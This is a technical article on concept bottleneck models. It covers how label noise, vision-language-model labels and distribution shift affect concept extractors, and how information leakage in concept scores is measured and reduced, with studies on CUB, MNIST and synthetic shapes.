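Suppose 20 of 100 pictures show a boat on water, 30 show only water and 50 show neither. One activation is 1 when a picture contains water and 0 otherwise, and another is 1 when it contains a hull and 0 otherwise. The first labeller marks a boat in all 50 pictures with water, and so makes 30 errors. The second flips 30% of the labels at random. On average it also makes 30 errors, missing 6 boats and marking 24 that aren't there, 9 of them in pictures of only water.

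| Average of label error × activation | Boat marked wherever there is water | 30% of labels flipped at random |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Hull | 0 | −0.06 |

The layer can get a perfect training score on the first set of labels by copying the water activation. Its "boat" score then measures water, and more pictures with the same labelling mistake won't help. No activation predicts the second set of labels better than the hull activation, so the layer still learns to detect boats from that set.

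The right-hand column isn't exactly zero, however. A flip can only turn "present" into "absent" or the reverse, so the direction of the error depends on the true value. If each label flips with probability γ, the average label for an image with true value c is

γ + (1 − 2γ)c.

At 30% noise, the soft score is 0.7 for pictures with a boat and 0.3 for pictures without one. A cutoff at 0.5 still separates them, as it does for any noise rate γ below one half, so the yes-or-no reading can be perfectly accurate. The soft scores, however, are compressed toward 0.5. In a linear head that gives "crest" a weight of 2, a crestless bird would get a contribution of +0.6 instead of 0. Schmalwasser and colleagues' claim that random errors cancel out is therefore true of the yes-or-no reading but only approximately true of the score. In their tests with 40% of labels flipped, the remaining correlations with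 individual activations were too weak to distinguish from chance.

### Labels from vision–language models

Vision–language models make labels easy to obtain, but their errors tend to be consistent. Schmalwasser and colleagues compared the labels from three such models with the true values on CUB and a set of artificial shapes. In every case, the errors correlated significantly with the fixed network's activations.

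The number of errors depends heavily on the images. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, checked CLIP and two other models against existing labels. The other two were Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes text prompts, and LLaVA, which answers questions about images. They used the datasets Shapes3d (computer renderings of simple objects), CelebA (photographs of celebrities) and CUB. In the table, the first figure is precision, the share of "present" labels that were right, and the second is recall, the share of present concepts that the model found.

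| Labeller | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

All three models did worst on colours and basic shapes, which should be easier to recognise than the parts of a bird. Debole and colleagues suspect that the renderings look too different from the photographs the models were trained on. A labeller's accuracy on one dataset is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on another.

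Systems that learn from such labels can classify well with very poor concepts. *Concepts Worth Having* compared a label-free CBM, which takes its labels from CLIP, with a standard CBM that had full human labels for the same 112 concepts. The label-free CBM identified CUB species about as well, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.67 against 0.69. But its concept scores were slightly worse than chance at separating birds that had a feature from birds that did not, at 0.45 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The standard CBM scored 0.97.

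An experiment with ChatGPT suggests one way this can happen. Park and colleagues asked it which of the CUB concepts each species has. The similarity between its answers and the dataset's labels was only 21.8%, yet a CBM trained on them reached a task accuracy of 68.5%, compared with 74.3% for the original labels. Randomly flipping 10% of the labels had lowered accuracy nearly three times as much. Because ChatGPT labelled species rather than photographs, every picture of a species had the same list of features. A model can identify a species even from a wrong list if that list differs from the others. Random flips make the lists vary between pictures of the same species, so they reduce task accuracy more, but the designer can at least see from the drop that something is wrong.

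A small number of expert labels can correct many of the extractor's errors. *Concepts Worth Having* proposes using the vision–language model's internal representation of images instead of its labels. Experts label a few images, and a statistical method called a Gaussian process predicts the concepts of a new image from labelled images with similar representations. It also estimates how uncertain each prediction is, which helps decide what the experts should label next. With about 340 annotated images per dataset and CLIP's representation, Debole and colleagues reached an F1 score for concepts of 0.82 on CUB, compared with 0.48 for the label-free CBM.

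The difference was also large on photographs of skin lesions, where the concepts were seven diagnoses. The three systems without expert labels scored between 0.50 and 0.57 at separating images with and without a concept (0.5 is chance), while the hybrid scored 0.88 with CLIP's representation. CLIP evidently encodes differences between lesions that matching images to phrases misses. *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports a similar pattern for birds and other animals. CLIP often scored expert-defined concepts wrongly despite classifying well, and a few labelled examples improved its concept accuracy considerably.

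### When the training pictures look different

An extractor can be bad even when its training labels are all correct. Many post-hoc CBMs learn their concepts from a separate, already labelled collection, as the skin-lesion system of Yuksekgonul and colleagues did. If "striped" means the same thing in that collection and in the task's own images, but the pictures look different, the difference is called a covariate shift. For example, a boundary that separates striped from plain fabrics in a network's activations may not separate striped from plain birds.

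Schmalwasser and colleagues estimate the risk with a result from the theory of domain adaptation, which studies how well a model transfers from one kind of data to another:

task error ≤ training-collection error + ½d + Ω + λ.

Both errors are average absolute differences between predicted and true concept values. The divergence d measures how much the network's representations of the two sets of pictures differ, and Ω allows for the limited number of examples. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that a single concept layer could achieve on both sets.

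To estimate d, they train a simple classifier to tell from the network's activations which set a picture belongs to. If the classifier is wrong a fraction ε of the time, then

d ≈ 2(1 − 2ε).

When the classifier can only guess, ε is 0.5 and d is 0, so the bound adds no penalty for the change of data. When the classifier is always right, d is 2 and the bound adds 1 to the error. Since concept values run from 0 to 1, the bound then allows any possible error. If the classifier is wrong 10% of the time, the bound still adds 0.8. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing possible training collections than for predicting how large an extractor's error will be.

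The main advantage of estimating the divergence is that it requires no concept labels for the task. On the artificial shapes, the estimate had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual change in error from one kind of picture to another. For CUB and Broden (a large collection of images with concept labels), the correlation was above 0.85, though two datasets give only four pairings of training and test data.

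The design of the bird test probably contributed to this result. To imitate a designer without concept labels for the task, the researchers took positive examples of each concept from one dataset and negative examples from the other. When the two datasets differ, a concept layer can do well in training just by telling them apart, and it will then fail on the task. This shortcut is easier to learn when the datasets are easier to distinguish, which by itself would make the divergence and the error rise together. Anyone who collects examples this way could realistically have the same problem, but the test is weaker evidence about the safer practice of taking positives and negatives from the same dataset.

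The estimate can also be too high or too low. If every picture in the training collection had a small watermark, the classifier would separate the sets perfectly even if the watermark had no effect on the detection of stripes. The estimate could be too low because the method treats λ as negligible, on the ground that the concept means the same thing in both sets. But if the network encodes stripes on fabric and stripes on feathers along different directions, one linear layer may not be able to detect both, and λ may be large.

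### Testing extractors with an oracle head

A trained head can classify well even from random directions in a network's activations, so Schmalwasser and colleagues also tested each extractor with an oracle head. The table below adds six training methods to the two described earlier. The single-object pictures came from 36 classes, such as red striped squares. The fixed network was small and had learned to recognise the same kinds of objects in pictures containing several at once. The rows differ only in how the concept layer was trained.

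| What the concept layer learned from | Concept accuracy | Own head | Oracle head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures from the task, correct labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all sharing the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Visually very different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Pictures from the task, 25% random label noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
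| Pictures from the task, CLIP labels | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Pictures from the task, DINOv3 labels | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Pictures from the task, Grounding DINO labels | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The system's own head scored at least 99% in every row, so its accuracy would not have exposed the change of data. Testing the extractor on its own training collection would not have exposed it either, because the extractor trained on very different pictures identified 98% of concepts correctly in pictures of that kind. With Grounding DINO's labels, the oracle head scored 4%, barely above the 2.8% expected from guessing among 36 classes.

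The row with random noise fits the theory well. The extractor matched its noisy training labels about 75% of the time and the true values 98% of the time, as expected if it had learned the concepts and ignored the flipped labels.

Concept accuracy and the oracle head's results differ in several rows, partly because concept accuracy depends on where the cutoff between "present" and "absent" lies. If an extractor ranks every picture correctly but its cutoff is in the wrong place, it will misread many concepts, but a head that compares its scores can still find the right class. This probably explains the second row, where the learned concept directions were almost identical to the ideal ones (cosine similarity 0.97, where 1 means the same direction) but 30% of readings were wrong.

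The opposite can happen when most concepts are absent from most pictures. Suppose each of the 36 classes combines one of four shapes, one of three colours and one of three textures. Each picture then has three concepts present and seven absent, so an extractor that never detects anything would be right 70% of the time but give the oracle head no information. An extractor that always misses the texture but gets everything else right would score 90%, yet the oracle head could only narrow the answer to three classes.

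An oracle head requires a known rule that maps concepts to classes. Artificial shapes have one by design, and for CUB the species-level labels could supply one. X-rays may not have one, because radiologists don't grade arthritis by applying a fixed formula to ten findings.

### Why the two noise studies disagree

Random noise hardly mattered in the shapes experiment, but it severely reduced task accuracy in the study by Park and colleagues. The noise level explains only part of this difference. Noise becomes much harder to average out as the share of flipped labels approaches 50%, because the gap between the average labels for "present" and "absent" shrinks from 0.5 at 25% noise to 0.2 at 40%. Measuring the smaller gap with the same relative precision takes about eight times as many images. But in the study by Park and colleagues, task accuracy on CUB had already fallen to 50.3% at 20% noise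 and 23.3% at 30%, the levels on either side of 25%.

Some of the difference comes from the head. The oracle head never learned from noisy labels, but the independently trained head on CUB did. At 30% noise, the independently trained head was 23.3% accurate, while a head that Park and colleagues trained on the same extractor's scores was 47.0% accurate. The concept readings were equally good in both cases, so the head alone accounts for those 24 points. It can't account for the whole difference, because the independently trained head reached 89.4% at the same noise level once all the readings were corrected.

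The amount of data and the difficulty of the task probably matter as well. CUB has about 30 training photographs for each of its 200 species, and many of its concepts are rare. AwA2 has about 750 photographs, including test photographs, for each of its 50 animals. In the same study, 20% noise lowered accuracy by 24 points on CUB but only 4 on AwA2, from 86.5% to 82.3%. At 40% noise, AwA2 accuracy dropped to 41.9%, so having more data probably delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

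The two studies also differ in that one trained only a linear layer on a fixed network, while Park and colleagues fine-tuned a whole network. A linear layer has limited capacity to memorise individual wrong labels, but a whole network can change its activations to fit them. The proof that random errors average out doesn't cover fine-tuning a whole network. It also assumes unlimited data, while a rare feature in CUB may appear in only a few hundred training images.

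The results conflict less than they first appear to. In both studies, the readings were more accurate than the labels behind them. On CUB, labels that were 80% correct led to readings that were 91.6% correct. The shapes experiment shows that a simple layer can recover from a good deal of random noise on an easy task, but not that the same holds for rare concepts, small datasets or fully trainable networks. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown. Running the oracle head on CUB with a fixed network and 25% noise would be a good start.

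### Why Grounding DINO ranks both first and last

Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest ranking labelling programs by how strongly their errors correlate with the network's activations, with lower values being better. On the artificial shapes, Grounding DINO had the lowest average at 0.142, followed by CLIP at 0.152 and DINOv3 at 0.155, so they call it the preferred choice by this criterion. With the oracle head, however, Grounding DINO came last at 4%, compared with 54% for CLIP and 78% for DINOv3.

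The differences in correlation are tiny, so the ranking may mean very little. Correlation also leaves out part of what the theory says is important. Writing δ for the label error c̃ − c, the quantity in the gradient condition is

E[δaⱼ] = ρⱼ · σ(δ) · σ(aⱼ) + E[δ] · E[aⱼ],

where ρⱼ is the correlation and σ the standard deviation. The ranking uses only ρⱼ. Two labellers can have the same correlation even if one makes far larger errors, and a tendency to miss a concept everywhere enters mainly through the average error E[δ], which correlation ignores. The researchers themselves say that labels do harm when their errors are both large and correlated, and they measure the size of the errors separately. A ranking by correlation alone drops half of that test.

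Averaging over concepts also hides how much harm failure on one group of concepts can do, because that failure counts as just one poor result among several good ones. Grounding DINO labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly but had trouble even detecting other concepts. The oracle head needs the shape, colour and texture of the same object, so failure on one group can spoil the answer for nearly every picture.

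Grounding DINO labels some datasets well. Its precision was 0.97 on CUB but 0.18 on Shapes3d, which is consistent with the researchers' explanation. They attribute its poor detection to the difference between the natural photographs it trained on and geometric shapes on a white background. A designer who wants to use it for x-rays can't rely on either figure, and would learn more by having an expert label a few hundred of the x-rays and checking each concept separately.

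## What leakage is and how it is measured

Leakage is the information in a concept score beyond the concept's true value. It can occur even when an extractor identifies the concept correctly in every image. For example, northern cardinals and cedar waxwings both have crests. If an extractor scores "crest" at about 0.95 for cardinals and 0.75 for waxwings, both readings are correct, but the head can distinguish the species by the crest score alone.

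Leakage, unlike a misreading, leaves the statement about the crest true, but part of the score's effect on the decision comes from something the word "crest" doesn't cover. A user who checks the listed concepts against the photograph will find nothing wrong.

Leakage also makes corrections risky. Parisini and colleagues imagine a system that recommends cancer treatment from biopsies, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts, so training may encode information about spread in the grade score. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly delete that information. Some researchers still defend leakage as a way to make up for missing concepts.

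### Detectors for digits that never appear

Early work blamed leakage on joint training, which lets the extractor adjust its scores to suit the head. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that it also happens in sequential training, where the extractor never sees the task labels. They took images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, left out every four and five, and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. The extractor scored two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", and the head used those scores to classify each digit as odd or even. Neither concept was present in any image, so a head given the true values could only guess, with 50% accuracy. With the extractor's soft scores, the head reached 69%.

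All the scores should have meant "absent", but they still varied from image to image. Mahinpei and colleagues explain that a soft score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "present" and "absent", so it also contains information about the image's position. The scores for "four" and "five" had correlations of −0.72 and −0.67 with position along the direction in which these images vary most. That position alone predicts whether the digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

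This is an extreme case, because the training images contained no fours or fives either. The extractor could learn to return low scores but not what a four looks like, so the concept names meant little from the start. Another of their experiments used concepts that the extractor could learn. Points on a plane fell into three groups, and each group was a concept. The true group predicted the task label with 74.5% accuracy, and the extractor picked the right group 87.0% of the time. But a head trained on the extractor's raw outputs reached 95.9%, close to the 99.3% of a network given the points' coordinates. The extractor had only mildly distorted the layout of the points, so the head could still recover roughly where each one lay. Compressing the outputs into the range from 0 to 1 lowered accuracy to 89.5%. The amount of leakage therefore depends partly on technical choices unrelated to what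 the concepts mean.

### A missing concept in a majority vote

Leakage can be much stronger when the task needs a concept that the system lacks. Mahinpei and colleagues drew three independent numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative. The three concepts were whether each number was positive, and the task was to say whether at least two were. They jointly trained a CBM with labels for only two of the concepts.

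| The two listed concepts | Share of cases | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both absent | 1/4 | always no |
| One present | 1/2 | yes if the third concept is present |
| Both present | 1/4 | always yes |

A head that knows the true values of the two listed concepts has to guess in half the cases, so its accuracy can't exceed 75%. (Mahinpei and colleagues put the ceiling at about 83%, but the network they trained on the true values reached 75%.) They also report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case, counting ties as half. Half of the "yes" cases have both listed concepts and half have one. Half of the "no" cases have one and half have none. A tie occurs only when both cases have exactly one, which has a probability of ½ × ½ = ¼. In all other pairs the "yes" case scores higher, so

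AUC = ¾ + ½ × ¼ = 0.875.

The CBM with two soft concepts reached 0.999. An invented set of scores shows how this is possible. Let each listed concept's score depend on the third concept as well:

| | Third concept absent | Third concept present |
|---|---|---|
| Listed concept absent | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Listed concept present | 0.7 | 0.9 |

With a cutoff at 0.5, both listed concepts are always read correctly. The head adds the two scores and answers "yes" if the total is above 1. The total is 0.2 or 0.6 when neither listed concept is present, and 1.4 or 1.8 when both are. When only one is present, the total is 0.8 without the third concept and 1.2 with it, so the head gets the undecided cases right too.

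The trained network may have encoded the missing third concept differently, but each of its scores predicted that concept with an AUC of about 0.75, the same as the invented scores give. The network predicted its own two concepts almost perfectly, with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.98. Joint training favours such an arrangement because moving a score from 1 to 0.7 raises the concept loss only slightly and can greatly reduce the task loss.

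Leakage also distorted the explanation of the rule. All three concepts matter equally in a majority vote, but the heads of these CBMs gave the first one too much importance.

### Why random concepts can support an accurate head

Mahinpei and colleagues also tried meaningless concepts. They drew random flat boundaries through the space of pixel values and labelled each image by which side of each boundary it fell on. The task was again to tell whether a digit was odd or even, this time with the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7.

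| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with yes-or-no values | Accuracy with soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network that saw the pixels reached 99%. With enough random concepts, the soft scores came fairly close to that, although the concepts had nothing to do with digits.

For post-hoc CBMs, Schmalwasser and colleagues explain this by reconstruction. The head doesn't need the concept directions to mean anything if it can recover the fixed network's activations from the scores:

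1. Let a be the list of the network's d activations and s = Pa the list of k concept scores. Each row of the matrix P is one concept's direction.
2. If k is at least d, random directions almost certainly include d that are linearly independent. A matrix P⁺ then exists that reverses the projection, so a = P⁺s.
3. The network's own final layer computes Wa. A head with the weights WP⁺ computes WP⁺s, which is the same thing.

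With two activations, for instance, the layer might compute "crest" as a₁ + a₂ and "black mask" as a₁ − a₂. Half the sum of the two scores is a₁ and half their difference is a₂. The head therefore has all the information the original network had, even if neither direction is related to crests or masks.

Random projections onto fewer directions than there are activations generally make it impossible to recover the activations exactly, but they still tend to preserve the distances between images, so classes that were far apart usually stay apart. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) uses this property, known as the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, to imitate an opaque extractor in its artificial data.

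High task accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an extractor has found its concepts, or even that the concepts are relevant. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that a score for "increased tremors" may predict Parkinson's disease well in a dataset where actual tremors do not. A designer could at least compare the system with one that uses the same number of random directions. If both classify equally well, the accuracy does not support the concept names.

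### Leakage in terms of mutual information

To put a number on leakage, researchers use mutual information. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about y before anyone looks at the evidence, measured in bits. A fair coin has 1 bit. The mutual information

I(ĉ; y) = H(y) − H(y | ĉ)

is the average amount by which knowing ĉ reduces that uncertainty. It is zero if ĉ and y are independent.

Parisini and colleagues distinguish two kinds of leakage. Concept-task leakage (CTL) is the extra information that a concept's score has about the answer, compared with the concept's true value:

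CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)).

The subtraction matters because a useful concept should say something about the answer. Interconcept leakage (ICL) is the extra information that two scores have about each other:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

Here the subtraction accounts for concepts that actually occur together, such as black crowns and black throats. Both measures range from 0 to 1, and a system's overall scores are averages over its concepts or pairs of concepts.

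In the majority task, the answer has an entropy of 1 bit, and the true value of one listed concept provides 0.19 bits about it. With the invented scores, one soft score provides 0.5 bits, so the concept-task leakage is 0.31. Each score has an entropy of 2 bits, and the two share 1 bit, which is the value of the third concept, so the interconcept leakage is 0.5. Neither score contains information about the true value of the other listed concept, so interconcept leakage can rise even when the leaked information concerns something outside the concept set.

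Makonnen and colleagues measure the leakage of all the scores together:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

Leakage is how much the scores reduce the uncertainty about the label that remains once all the true concept values are known. The researchers estimate it by training two classifiers, one on the true values and one on the true values plus the scores. In artificial data with controlled leakage, the estimates fell as expected when they reduced the leakage. Some estimates were negative, which true leakage cannot be, so small values deserve caution.

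The two approaches can disagree. For a single concept, a standard identity gives

I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y) = I(ĉᵢ; y | cᵢ) − I(cᵢ; y | ĉᵢ).

The first term on the right is the information that leaked in. The second is the information about the answer that the extractor lost by measuring the concept badly. Concept-task leakage is the first minus the second, so an extractor that loses as much as it leaks scores zero. A low score is the strongest evidence of little leakage when the concept readings are also accurate.

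### How the measures compare

Before these formulas, researchers mostly looked for leakage by testing purity or using interventions. Mahinpei and colleagues test purity by trying to predict each concept from the scores of the others. If the concepts are independent, the AUC should be 0.5. Intervention loss is the accuracy of a head trained on the true concept values minus the accuracy of the system's own head, when both receive the true values. The table shows each measure's value for the invented scores in the majority task.

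| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Concept accuracy | 100% |
| Purity, tested on the two listed concepts | 0.5 (perfectly pure) |
| Intervention loss | 0 |
| Concept-task leakage | 0.31 |
| Interconcept leakage | 0.5 |
| Information beyond the true concepts, I(y; ĉ given c) | 0.5 bits |

Concept accuracy, purity and intervention loss all miss the leakage. The purity test would detect it if labels for the third concept were available, but a designer who had those labels would probably have included the concept. Intervention loss misses it because the head, given the true values of the two concepts, predicts as well as any head could from those two alone.

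In other cases, intervention loss is very informative. Parisini and colleagues trained two CBMs on computer-rendered shapes, with different weights on concept accuracy. Both models predicted every concept and every final answer correctly. When the researchers replaced the predicted concept scores with true values, one model's accuracy did not change and the other's fell by 67 percentage points.

A loss of this kind is not quite proof of leakage, though they treat it as certain proof. Suppose an extractor returns exactly 0.3 for "absent" and 0.7 for "present". These scores contain no extra information, but a head trained on them gives the concept a large weight to make up for the narrow range. Replacing 0.3 and 0.7 with 0 and 1 then exaggerates the concept's influence and can change the answer.

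A purity measure also has to account for concepts that are naturally correlated. The oracle impurity score does this by subtracting how well the true concepts predict one another. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) instead compares how closely each true concept matches its best and second-best predictors, and treats a large gap as a sign of purity. However, the gap would be small for strongly correlated concepts even with a perfect extractor.

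Studies differ on how well the oracle impurity score measures leakage. Parisini and colleagues found that it was well above zero for models that should not leak and varied a lot when they repeated the measurement. On CUB, its correlation with intervention loss was 0.44, compared with 0.72 for concept-task leakage and 0.67 for interconcept leakage. On images of skin lesions, the three correlations were −0.06, 0.49 and 0.41, in the same order. But *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) found that the score ranked models on CUB much as a direct measure of leaked information did, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

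The studies may disagree because they used different measures. Parisini and colleagues judged the scores against intervention loss, which they call a coarse measure. Almudévar and colleagues deliberately left some known attributes out of the concept set and measured how much the scores revealed about those attributes. This is closer to what leakage means, but they compared only a few models, some of which they had designed to leak very little.

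### What recent benchmarks found

Real datasets rarely come with a complete and correct set of concepts, so it is hard to tell whether a failure comes from the model or the data. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses generated pictures of robots, whose type follows a known rule based on body parts such as foot shape. It compares four designs: the standard CBM, the concept embedding model (CEM), the ProbCBM, which represents each concept as a probability distribution, and the ECBM, which scores how well concepts and labels fit together. The table shows task accuracy before and after correcting all uncertain concepts to their true values.

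| Model | Concepts from the rule: before | After | Concepts labelled by CLIP: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 84.5% | 92.0% | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| CEM | 84.2% | 89.2% | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| ProbCBM | 86.8% | 90.2% | 82.1% | 73.8% |
| ECBM | 87.3% | 91.0% | 83.8% | 72.9% |

True values helped all four designs when the concepts came from the rule and had correct labels, but made three of the four worse when the labels came from CLIP. (The CBM in the CLIP columns is the label-free version.) To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded the model's own concept scores to yes or no. Accuracy fell by a similar amount even though no yes-or-no reading changed, so they concluded that the heads relied on leakage. They saw the same drop on two real datasets. The test is simple and needs no concept labels, but rounding also changes the scale of the scores and removes legitimate uncertainty,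 either of which could account for part of the drop.

The CEM could have leaked information even though its accuracy did not change. Skirzyński and colleagues point out that it was uncertain about only 5% of the robots, so few of its concepts needed correcting. Its head also receives vectors, which can carry much more information than a yes or no. Parisini and colleagues note that CEMs on CUB classify about as well when up to 90% of the concepts are missing. As they trained CEMs to predict concepts more strictly, leakage disappeared from the concept probabilities, but information about other concepts built up in the vectors. A designer who measured only the probabilities could find almost no leakage in a model that largely bypassed its concepts.

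The ECBM poses a similar problem. Until someone intervenes, it predicts the label from its encoding of the image, so low leakage in its concept scores would be weak evidence of how it made that prediction.

Leakage can also inflate CEMs' scores on intervention tests. During training, some concepts are set to their true values, which selects each concept's "present" or "absent" vector. The model can learn to put more information about the answer into whichever vector matches the truth. Correcting a concept then also adds that extra information. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage and found it in two of their five datasets, including CUB.

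However, extra information is not always usable. In one robot experiment, the concept set lacked some types of foot that appeared only in the test images. A classifier trained on the CEM's vectors for robots with these new feet recovered the general foot shape with 99% accuracy, but classifiers trained on familiar feet reached only 30% to 90% on the new ones. The vectors contained the missing information, but in a form that a head trained on familiar robots couldn't reliably use.

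Alshami and colleagues applied the concept-task score to five designs, using CUB and two datasets with labelled object parts. They report that soft concepts leak more than hard ones and that leakage falls when training aims for higher concept accuracy. Hard concepts often lowered task accuracy and made the models harder to train.

### Whether hard concepts can leak

Rounding every score to yes or no removes the difference between 0.95 and 0.75. Parisini and colleagues therefore write that hard CBMs, which in their usage are also independently trained, cannot leak by definition. Both of their leakage scores stayed close to zero for these models on all their datasets.

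Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident, because 100 random yes-or-no concepts predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 78% accuracy. Makonnen and colleagues cite their paper for the claim that hard concepts leak too, though less than soft ones. But the comparison appears to use the true sides of the random boundaries, and knowing which side of 100 boundaries an image is on reveals a good deal about where it lies. Information in the true values of concepts is a sign that the concepts themselves describe more than the designer intended, and isn't leakage in the sense used here.

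The extractor's errors give a better reason for doubt. Suppose two equally common species both lack crests, but the extractor wrongly reports a crest for 40% of birds of the first species and never for the second. The true crest values don't help tell the species apart, but a head that predicts the first species when the extractor reports a crest, and the second otherwise, is right 70% of the time. The concept-task leakage is 0.24, even though the extractor reports only yes or no.

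A hard CBM of the kind Parisini and colleagues describe could not learn this trick, because its head's training data contains none of the extractor's errors, but a head trained on the rounded readings could. Rounding therefore limits how much can leak through each concept, while training the head on true values stops it from learning to exploit what remains.

### Remedies and what they cost

Changing the usual design choices can prevent some leakage. Parisini and colleagues found that systems leaked more when training put little weight on the concepts, and when the scores were logits instead of probabilities. Removing some of the concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. A head too simple for the task increased it in 7 of 9, because the extractor had to encode the relationships that the head couldn't express. This is a trade-off for designers, who choose linear heads so that people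 can read them. Putting more weight on the concepts reduced leakage only up to a point. In some cases, very large weights made the models fail at the task or leak more again.

Training an ordinary CBM encourages each score to contain everything about its concept but doesn't discourage it from containing other information. Almudévar and colleagues' Minimal CBM adds a term to the training loss that penalizes scores that are hard to predict from the concept's true value. For a yes-or-no concept, this penalty pulls every "present" score towards 3 and every "absent" score towards −3, whatever else the image shows. They measured leakage as the share of uncertainty about the left-out attributes that the scores removed, beyond what the true concepts revealed. The table compares an ordinary CBM with a Minimal CBM under the strongest penalty.

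| Dataset | Leakage: CBM | Leakage: Minimal CBM | Task accuracy: CBM | Task accuracy: Minimal CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (images of simple objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The fall from 99.9% to 24.9% shows that the ordinary CBM's answers on MPI3D depended little on its concepts. Both models predicted every concept there correctly. The penalty had much less effect on photographs. Leakage hardly changed on CIFAR-10, and the reduction on CUB was within the margin of error. Concept accuracy fell by at most half a point, so the penalty mainly reduced task accuracy. Interventions also became more reliable. The Minimal CBM kept improving as more concepts were corrected, whereas correcting many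 concepts could make an ordinary CBM worse.

Moreau and colleagues penalise concept-task leakage directly. Their penalty squares the difference between how much information the predicted concept and the true concept contain about the answer, so a score is also penalised for containing too little. Their head adds up one learned curve per concept instead of multiplying each score by a fixed weight, which makes it more flexible while still letting a user look at each concept's curve. They report much less leakage, with task accuracy that matches networks without a bottleneck. But as described earlier, the penalty is zero when a score leaks exactly as much information as it loses, so the separate loss for concept accuracy has to prevent this.

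Other remedies try to move the extra information out of the labelled concept scores. When Mahinpei and colleagues added an unlabelled third unit to the majority task, it did not reliably learn the missing concept. The two labelled scores still predicted that concept with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69, compared with about 0.75 before. Concept whitening, which removes correlations between concepts, did not stop leakage in their tests either, partly because two quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other, as a number and its square can.

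In *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024) accept some leakage but show where it occurs. They first train a decision tree to sort examples through a series of yes-or-no questions about their true concept values. At the end of each branch, they check whether the soft scores for the concepts used along that branch can divide its examples further. Those examples all have the same true values for these concepts, so any useful division must come from leakage, and the fall in entropy measures the amount. A user can then see which decisions depend on concepts alone and which also depend on, say, whether the score for "thick" was above a certain number.

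## Does leakage make an explanation false?

The argument against leakage has three steps:

1. A CBM's explanation presents the decision as resting on the named concepts.
2. When a system leaks, its head also uses information that those names don't cover.
3. The explanation therefore misstates the reasons for the decision.

The argument is strongest in the cancer example from Parisini and colleagues, in which a system with no concept for spread encodes it in the score for tumour grade. Grade is how aggressive a tumour looks under a microscope, and doctors assess it separately from spread. Suppose the extractor returns 0.9 for high-grade tumours that have spread and 0.6 for high-grade tumours that haven't, and the head recommends chemotherapy when the score is above 0.8.

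If the score for tumour grade also carries information about the cancer's spread, two patients with high-grade tumours can get different recommendations. The explanation for the patient who gets chemotherapy is "because the tumour is high grade", but the other patient's tumour is high grade too. The recommendations differ because of the spread, which the explanation leaves out. A doctor who relied on that explanation would wrongly expect the system to recommend chemotherapy for every high-grade tumour. In the worst case, as Almudévar and colleagues point out, a score could encode the entire input and still predict its concept.

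However, some kinds of leakage don't necessarily make an explanation false. In the tumour example, the grade score also carries information about spread, so its contribution is mislabelled. If that information reached the head through a separate, unnamed unit instead, the grade's contribution could be exactly what its name suggests. The explanation would then omit a reason but correctly describe the one it gives, so it would mislead only readers who assumed it was complete.

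### The accuracy cost of an incomplete vocabulary

Espinosa Zarlenga defends leakage by arguing that real vocabularies are almost always incomplete. Labels are expensive, and designers rarely know in advance which concepts a task will need. Generating concepts with a language model doesn't solve the problem, since these CBMs still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. A concept set is complete if I(Y; X | C) is close to zero, meaning that the image adds almost no information about the answer once the true concept values are known.

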